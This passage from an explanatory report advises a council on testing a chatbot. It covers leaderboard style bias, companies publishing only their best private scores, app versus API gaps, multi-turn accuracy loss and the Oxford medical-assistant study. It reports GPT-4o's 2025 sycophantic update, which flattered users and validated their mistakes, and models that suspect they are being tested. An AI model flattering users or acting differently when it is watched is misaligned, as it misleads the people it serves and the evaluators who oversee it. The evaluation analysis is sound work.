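where $z$ measures how much the two answers differ in style and $\gamma$ measures how much voters respond to the difference. The researchers included length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the others ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If two chatbots are equally strong, a one-unit advantage on the length scale gives the longer-winded one about 56% of the votes.

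After the correction for presentation, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are long out of date, but the size of the changes shows how much presentation could affect a model's rank. LMSYS acknowledges that some of the effect may not be bias. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and the votes alone can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

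Tone matters too, though probably less. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used an AI model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the researchers adjusted for model strength and other features of style, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and emojis had almost none.

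Neither analysis checked whether the winning answers were true. *Style Over Substance* (2025) looked at accuracy directly and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. It proposed rating qualities such as accuracy separately instead of combining everything in one score. This made AI judges noticeably better, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve ratings from the public. A separate accuracy rating may not help much if the person giving it doesn't know the answer. If the council invites residents to score the chatbot's replies, it should still have an officer check the replies against the rules.

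Developers can also learn what voters like. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can rank higher by exploiting a taste for lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that less than 1% of biased training data was enough to introduce a significant bias. A developer can therefore raise a model's ranking by improving the layout and length of its answers without making them more accurate.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

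The most prominent criticism of the ranking concerns how companies enter it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models in the ranking.

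Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model, and random variation in the votes typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points above the model's true strength on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

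The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. It estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also says that any developer could test privately, under a policy LMArena published in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing.

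LMArena also rejected a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The experiment with real entries is better evidence. LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is noise, but a developer who can pick the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies avoided this point. Both sides' figures give buyers reason to ignore small differences in rank.

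A bigger concern is that developers may improve a chatbot's test results without improving much else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of a model's training data that came from the ranking site from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related set of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This suggests that training on one kind of question can produce a large gain on that kind and little improvement on others. However, LMArena objected that the experiment used an AI judge and no human votes, so it doesn't show how far the model would have climbed in the real ranking.

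The version of Llama 4 that ranked well was different from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking's operators, who said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A council that relies on a ranking should therefore ask its supplier which version earned the score.

### The ranking's rules in 2026

The operators have since tightened several rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Privately tested models keep a "preliminary" label after release until they receive enough new votes. Developers may still test several versions privately and choose the best one,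 but the rules limit the benefit of doing so.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists further controls. Arena filters out voters whose choices look arbitrary, limits the influence of frequently repeated questions, and discards conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupts an ordinary chat. It found that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and the model from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, so it corrected for both. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*.

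These measures make the ranking a fairer record of what people prefer, but it still leaves out most products a council would buy. The version of the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* admits only "first-party foundation models", meaning general-purpose models entered by the companies that made them. A council chatbot that a supplier built by adding instructions and documents to another company's model would not qualify.

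Votes are still good evidence of some things. Voters bring their own questions and can ask new ones every day, which makes the test hard to memorise. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*, drew on more than 240,000 votes, far more opinions than a trial chat could gather. LMArena argues that systems designed for people should be judged partly by what people prefer, and that is hard to dispute. If residents consistently preferred one of two accurate explanations of a council tax bill, the council would learn something about clarity that an officer who already understands the bill might miss.

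### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users had liked the update in testing, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

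In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses a set of reward signals to rate the model's responses, then makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI believes that the new changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But nobody specifically identified sycophancy in this testing, and OpenAI's pre-release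 checks didn't include a test for it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, even though its formal tests and users' reactions were positive. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

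OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some users try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include the test results, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning signs were. But the company had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. The informal chats came closest to finding the problem, while the larger, more systematic test of users' approval gave a misleading result. A trial chat can reveal a fault that no one has thought to measure, but this only helps if somebody acts on the testers' discomfort.

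### How approval can rise while reliability falls

People often enjoy hearing that they are right, so a chatbot can gain approval by agreeing with them when they are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 residents write to the council's chatbot and that 200 of them have a mistaken idea of the rules, such as the belief that they can ignore a fine while they appeal. One version of the chatbot corrects them and another agrees with them. Both are right 95% of the time for the other 800 residents, 80% of whom press the thumbs-up button. (All the figures are invented.)

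| | Version that corrects residents | Version that agrees with them |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from the 800 | 640 | 640 |
| Thumbs-up from the 200 | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) |
| Overall approval | 74% | 80% |
| Correct answers to the 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Correct answers to the 200 | 190 (95%) | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 76% |

The agreeable version is six points more popular but 19 points less accurate. Residents it misleads may not find out until they receive a penalty, long after they have pressed the button. If the supplier uses the button to choose between the versions, it will keep the less accurate one.

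The council's trial probably couldn't have distinguished between the two versions. Staff know the rules, so they probably didn't build a mistaken belief into any of their 20 questions, and a sycophantic chatbot has nothing to agree with when the user expresses no opinion.

Sycophancy is measurable, but general measures of a chatbot's quality may leave it out. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no figure for how often the model wrongly agreed with users, before or after the change. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which scores AI systems on failures during longer tasks. Its announcement names unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion as examples, but doesn't mention sycophancy. A good score on such an index therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot isn't sycophantic.

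The council could make a simple measurement of its own by asking each question in two ways. One version is neutral: "Do I have to pay a fine while I appeal?" The other includes a mistaken belief: "I don't have to pay while I appeal, do I?" The sycophancy rate is then

$$\frac{\text{questions answered correctly in neutral form but wrongly in leading form}}{\text{questions answered correctly in neutral form}}$$

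If the chatbot answers 40 of 50 neutral questions correctly, then gets 10 of those 40 wrong when the resident suggests the wrong answer, the rate of changed answers is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway, so staff should also ask the neutral versions twice. If 2 of the 40 answers go wrong on repetition, the resident's suggestion probably caused about 8 of the 10 changes, and the rate is closer to 20%. The test should also include residents who are right about the rules, because a useless chatbot that contradicted everybody would score perfectly on the first measure.

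## Checking whether the result holds in real use

Suppose the council's staff ran their trial on a demonstration version of the chatbot. They typed 20 complete questions, one at a time, and knew enough about council services to judge the answers. Residents will use the finished product on the council's website. Some will need several messages to explain what they want, and most will have to act on answers they can't check. Researchers have studied each of these differences, and each can make a chatbot less accurate or useful than it appeared in the test.

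### The app and the API

Most testers reach a model through its API, the programming connection that developers use. The public uses an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and its own settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes for two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini.

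The researchers took their questions from nine benchmarks. Six cover topics such as school science, arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, and for these the researchers used an existing selection of 858 especially informative questions. The other three test for social bias, gaps in specialist knowledge and sycophancy. Software typed each question into a new chat in the app and sent the same text through the API within seconds. The researchers did this five times for every question, between March and May 2026. They turned off memory, personalisation and web search so that little would differ except whether the question went through the app or the API.

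Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 5.6 points. Answers through the API were also more consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app. Every system did worse in the app on both measures, but the drop was much larger for some than for others.

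| System | Accuracy lost in the app (points) | Agreement, API | Agreement, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

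A loss of 3.4 points matters more when errors are otherwise rare. If a chatbot answered 95% of enquiries correctly in an API test and 91.6% on the council's website, wrong answers would rise from 50 to 84 per 1,000 enquiries.

The gap depended heavily on the task, so the council couldn't correct a supplier's score by subtracting 3.4 points. It was 0.3 points on school science questions and 11.9 on the sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both parties to the same dispute in about 56% of cases in the app, compared with 27% through the API. Across the eight benchmarks other than the sycophancy test, the gap averaged about 2.4 points. In a few cases the app did better. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored 93.9% on the social bias test in the app and 91.5% through the API.

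The systems also ranked differently in the app than through the API. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.96 for specialist knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 for general knowledge, where every system scored above 90%. A buyer who chooses among good chatbots based on a difference of a point or two on an API test may therefore not get the one that does best in the app.

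Wang and colleagues also say that moving from the API to the app can lower scores as much as going back a whole model version. That comparison is weaker than it sounds. GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 5.0 points in the app (a simple average over the nine benchmarks, which differs slightly from the figure in the table), while GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring which model was ahead. But GPT-5.4 Instant, the newer model, scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks and 1.3 points lower overall, so going back a version would have slightly raised the average score.

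### Trying to copy the app's behaviour

To see whether copying an app's settings would let API tests stand in for the app, the researchers added publicly circulating copies of the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, so the instructions may explain much of the app's extra variation. But the gap in accuracy barely changed. Across the five systems for which copies existed, the average absolute difference between API and app scores went from 6.5 points to 6.4. With the added instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant's score on a sentence-completion test fell from 88% to 63%, while the app scored 91%.

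The researchers also varied the settings that control how randomly four models choose their words, and found no significant effect on accuracy on two benchmarks. Changing how much a model reasons before it answers had a significant effect in only one of eight comparisons. The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and companies may use settings that outsiders can't access, so testers have to test the app itself to learn how it behaves.

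The study can't establish what causes the gap. Companies don't reveal exactly which model version their apps use, so the researchers matched each app to the closest API model, and some of the gap may come from slight differences between the two. Turning off web search made the comparison fairer but less like ordinary use, where a search might supply a missing fact or a wrong one. The questions were also unlike anything a resident would type. Each science question, for instance, came after 25 worked examples. The results are good evidence that scores don't carry over automatically, but they are a poor guide to the size of the gap for ordinary enquiries.

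The council's supplier has probably built its chatbot on a model that it reaches through an API, then added instructions, a document search and filters. These additions could also affect the chatbot's answers, and Wang and colleagues tested no products of this kind. The council should therefore run its trial in the chat window that residents will use, with the documents and settings planned for launch. If it can't, it should record that in its list of assumptions.

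Test messages should also read like ordinary enquiries, because some 2026 models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases in an alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested.

### Questions that arrive in pieces

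A council officer might ask, "Which permit does a carer need to park in zone B on weekdays?" A resident might start with "how do i get a parking permit", then mention that it's for their mother's carer, then that she comes on weekdays, and finally the zone. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how a chatbot's accuracy changes when the same information arrives over several messages like this.

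Researchers took tasks with known answers and split each one into small pieces. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the chatbot must work out how long he needs to get 60. The split version first asks how long until he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and, finally, the melting. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A chatbot that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when the last message arrives.

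A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best suited the conversation. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds: writing code, querying databases, giving commands to software, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They ran each task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. When a chatbot gave several answers during a conversation, they counted the best one.

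Every model did worse when the task came in pieces, losing an average of 39% of its single-message score. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% on maths and from 93% to 46% on database queries. The paper also gives the overall drop as 90% to 65%, a relative loss of only 28%, but its detailed results match the 39% figure.

When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score. Therefore, little of the loss came from rewording, and most came from spreading the information over several messages.

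### Lost ability or lost consistency?

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. If $S$ is the set of scores from ten runs of the same task, then

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ is the score that a model reaches in its best runs (the 90th percentile) and $P_{10}$ the score in its worst runs (the 10th). When the tasks came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same task averaged about 50 points.

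Suppose a chatbot solves a maths problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole problem at once, but in seven of ten when it gets the problem in pieces. Its average score falls from 100 to 70. Its aptitude stays at 100 because its best runs are still perfect, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. By these definitions, the entire drop in its average score comes from lower consistency.

But a chatbot that solved the same problem in only two of the ten runs would also get an aptitude score of 100, so aptitude, like pass@k, measures only what a chatbot can do on a good run.

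The researchers traced the problem to several behaviors. The chatbots often answered too early, guessed the missing details, and kept relying on those first answers even after new information contradicted them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long replies, which tended to contain more assumptions. For example, if a resident asks what a permit costs, the chatbot may quote the price for a private car. When the resident later mentions that the permit is for a work van, the chatbot may change its wording but keep the same price.

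Simple remedies helped only a little. Setting the randomness as low as possible still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs. When the user repeated all the earlier details in every message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 65%, still far below the 93% it got from a single complete message. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, the researchers add that warning the model to expect incomplete requests improved scores by about 1%. They sensibly advise users to start a new chat and put everything in one message, but few residents will know they need to do this.

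In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task across just two messages still caused a large drop in performance. The experiment used only 31 tasks, all more complex than average, so performance may drop less when a simple enquiry is split in two.

### How newer models cope

The same team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming tasks.

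*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eight models tested on code, databases, software commands and maths. Splitting a task across messages lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 percentage points. But GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at or above 85% accuracy on code in every multi-message version, perhaps because developers have put so much work into coding assistants. Both models' accuracy fell more on the other kinds of task. The council therefore has little reason to expect that good results in programming conversations will carry over to conversations about parking permits.

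The problem seems fixable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to handle a request given in pieces as they would handle it whole, which brought them back to 92–100% of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models had the ability all along and do worse because they misunderstand what the user means. Developers need to know which explanation is right to decide what to repair, but residents get the wrong answer in both cases.

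Council chatbots usually search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 general-knowledge questions that require several facts. They scored each answer by how closely its wording matched the correct answer. The average score fell 11.7%, from 43.6 when the models got the complete question to 38.5 when the clues came one at a time. The gap between a model's good and bad runs grew by 47%.

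Part of the loss came from the search. In the main test, the system searched with everything the user had written so far. When it searched with only the latest message, the loss grew to 16.3%. In the council's case, for example, a search for "she comes on weekdays" won't find the page about carers' permits. Wording also mattered. A simple keyword search found 46% of the passages it needed when given the original question, but only 19% when given the same information as a list of clues.

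The rest of the loss came after the search. Even when the system had found every passage it needed in both formats, answers scored 11.6 points lower in the conversation. Improving the council's document search would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Scores on complete questions didn't show which models would do nearly as well in conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both formats but lost 5.4 points in conversation. Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth on complete questions and lost only 0.7 points, although its results varied almost twice as much from run to run. The search method that scored best on complete questions lost more in conversation than any other method.

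### Corrections and follow-up questions

People also correct themselves. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the user proposed a change to the task and accepted it, and by 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then dropped it. A resident who writes "actually it's for my car, no sorry, the van" could cause the same kind of error.

Models have different weaknesses. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an out-of-date price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent. Grok 4.5 retained the detail that the user owned a cat and identified lilies as poisonous to cats, but it still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to them.

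Follow-up questions may be harder as well. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, the highest score on each. *ToolTurns* cautions that its AI judge didn't see the evidence from earlier in the conversation, which may have made some good follow-up answers look unsupported. In *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-5 Chat also did worse over several turns than in its own single-message answers.

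Laban's team used software to play the user, as did Handa and Azad, and real residents may behave differently. Some will put everything in their first message. Others will never mention a crucial detail, whereas the simulated user always supplied it in the end. Laban's team thinks the simulations probably understate the losses in real use. This is plausible, but a simulated user that always holds information back could also exaggerate them.

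The council can run a small version of the experiment itself. Staff could ask each question in full, then start a new chat and give the same details over three or four messages, with a correction in some of them. They would count the questions that the chatbot answers correctly when asked in full but wrongly when given the details gradually. They should judge the final answer and note any earlier one that a resident might have acted on.

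### The Oxford study of people using chatbots

A chatbot can give the right answer and still leave the user with the wrong idea. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), compared how well chatbots performed alone with how well people performed when using them.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about ordinary health problems and agreed on the right course of action in each. The options ranged from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that a person in each situation should consider. One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache during an evening out. The scenarios also contain irrelevant details, as real cases do.

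The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, deciding what to do and naming the medical conditions behind the decision. This produced 600 responses per group.

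| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

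On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. For example, if a third of the chatbot users had succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

The results for choosing what to do were less dramatic. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time. Participants using any of the chatbots were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. So the chatbots led people to decisions that were about as good as those they would have made with a web search.

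The 60-point gap for medical conditions may exaggerate the drop in performance. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and they did not penalize wrong guesses. A model that writes a long list therefore has more chances to score than a participant, who named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this scoring rule can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one, since the researchers scored both groups the same way.

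Participants' opinions of the models did little to reveal the problem. Those who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the information went missing

Some participants never gave the chatbot all the information it needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant who was given the gallstones scenario didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

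The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion at first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In the most worrying case, two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked the other person whether theirs did too.

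The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of them were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than they would have at random.

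Some participants did catch or check for the chatbot's mistakes, however. One noticed that it had misunderstood the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another withheld a detail in order to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

To check whether simpler tests would have predicted these results, the researchers gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model succeeded in the matching scenario.

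An exam question states the relevant facts clearly and requires one choice from a short list. The model doesn't need to find out what the patient has left out, and nobody needs to understand its reply. The participants and chatbots failed at those steps, so even a perfect exam score couldn't have shown that they would succeed.

The researchers then replaced the participants with another language model, told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. In 300 simulated conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, far better than the real people did. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

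The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. If the artificial patients' success rate in choosing the right action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, the real participants' rate was only about 2 or 3 points higher, with a wide margin of error. For naming conditions, the two groups' success rates were unrelated across scenarios. The artificial patients probably reported their symptoms more fully and made better use of the replies, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

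This result also matters for the studies of longer conversations, because most of them used simulated users. Their comparisons between formats are still informative, since the same simulated user was used in both. But the council shouldn't expect to see the same 11.7% or 39% loss among its own residents.

### Would newer models do better?

The most obvious objection to the Oxford study is that current models are far more capable than the ones it tested between August and October 2024. Bean, Payne and colleagues acknowledge that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they say it's unclear whether people would get better results from using them.

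Better medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already managed that in 94.9% of cases. They had more room to improve in choosing the right action. A newer model might also ask better questions, or give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Those improvements could make a real difference but wouldn't show up in an exam.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) provides newer evidence from 238 conversations based on real patients' questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, while GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. By the second follow-up, GPT-5's lead had shrunk from 17.0 points to 8.8. The newer model was better throughout, but the opening questions exaggerated its advantage. The follow-ups may have been harder questions, so the conversation itself may not have caused the whole drop.

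That benchmark scores the chatbot's answers, not what people understood or decided to do, so the objection remains open. A company that says its new model has solved the problem could show it by repeating the Oxford experiment with that model. Until someone does, the study is strong evidence that a knowledgeable chatbot can fail to help people, but weaker evidence about how often this happens with late-2026 models.

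The study has other limits. Participants were imagining an illness, so they didn't have the fear or pain that might have changed how carefully they described their symptoms. They also used a research chat window connected to the models by API, without the extra features of a commercial app. Medical questions are also harder than most council questions, because people often don't know which symptoms matter. A resident usually knows the address and the type of vehicle, but may not know that the parking zone or the date on a penalty notice affects the answer.

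### Testing the chatbot with residents

For a council enquiry to end well, the resident has to provide enough detail, the chatbot has to answer correctly, and the resident has to understand the answer and act on it. If an enquiry succeeds only when all of these things happen, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{enough detail}) \times P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{enough detail}) \times P(\text{right action} \mid \text{correct answer})$$

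Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of residents give enough detail, the chatbot answers 95% of those residents correctly, and 85% of the residents who get a correct answer act on it as they should. The success rate is then $0.85 \times 0.95 \times 0.85$, or about 69%, not counting residents who would do the right thing anyway. The staff's 20 questions tested only whether the chatbot answers correctly when it is given enough detail.

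On these figures, getting the chatbot to ask for missing details and give a clear next step might be a better investment than a more accurate model. If those changes raised the other two figures to 95%, the overall success rate would reach about 86%. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% instead would bring it to only about 72%.

The council could use the Oxford design to measure the whole process. Staff would write short situations based on past enquiries, such as a penalty notice that arrived while the driver was in hospital, and agree on the right outcome for each. They would then ask residents to deal with the situation using the chatbot and write down what they would do next, by what date and at what cost. Staff would mark those notes first and read the chatbot's replies later, to try to find out what went wrong.

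A second group of residents should handle the same situations using the council's existing website. Researchers in the Oxford study learned from their control group that people could do better without a chatbot, which they had no reason to expect from the models' own scores. The council should include people who rarely use chatbots and people who find official English difficult, because staff are least able to guess how they will phrase a question. It could start with a handful of residents. Their conversations may be enough to show that people leave out their parking zone and that the chatbot doesn't ask for it.

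## How many questions and repeats a claim of reliability needs

A handful of residents can reveal that a fault exists, but showing that faults are rare takes many more questions. The number depends on the error rate the council would accept, and on whether it wants to know how often the chatbot answers correctly on average or whether it answers the same enquiry correctly every time.

### What 20 clean answers rule out

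Suppose the chatbot gets a proportion $p$ of residents' enquiries wrong, and staff pick $n$ enquiries independently and at random. Each answer is right with probability $1-p$, so the chance of seeing no errors at all is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, $p_u$, therefore satisfies

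$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 questions this gives 13.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

The rule of three approximates the limit as $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 20 questions it gives 15%, which is slightly too high, but it is accurate for longer runs. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug-safety staff now use it to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never occurred in a trial.

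The last column of the table assumes that the council receives 30,000 enquiries a year, an invented figure.

| Clean answers in a row | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Wrong answers a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 4,200 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 1,700 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 890 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 90 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 30 |

The council needs 299 answers without an error to bring the limit just below 1%. The 13.9% limit means only that a chatbot with that error rate would answer 20 questions without an error one time in 20. It is not an estimate, and the chatbot's error rate may be far lower. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 13.9%, since that chance would depend on what the council believed before the test.

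Chatbots with lower error rates pass much more often. If 2% of answers are wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 questions is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. The staff would see a perfect trial two times out of three, although 600 residents a year would get a wrong answer. Even a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of a perfect trial. If the council tried ten such chatbots, planning to choose one with a perfect score, it would have a 73% chance of finding one.

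A longer test will probably turn up some errors, and the council should decide in advance how to treat them. With one error, the test needs 473 questions to keep the upper limit below 1%, and with two errors it needs 628. If the supplier corrects the mistakes, staff must use new questions for the next test, because correct answers to the old ones would only show that the corrections worked.

All these figures assume that staff recognise every mistake. If they notice only half, the 20 clean answers are compatible with an error rate of about 28%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report none. For the council, checking each answer against the written rules is more thorough than reading it and finding it plausible.

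### Related questions and missing topics

Twenty questions provide less evidence when they resemble one another. If staff asked about each of five topics in four ways, and the chatbot always gets a topic entirely right or entirely wrong, the twenty questions amount to only five tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 45%.

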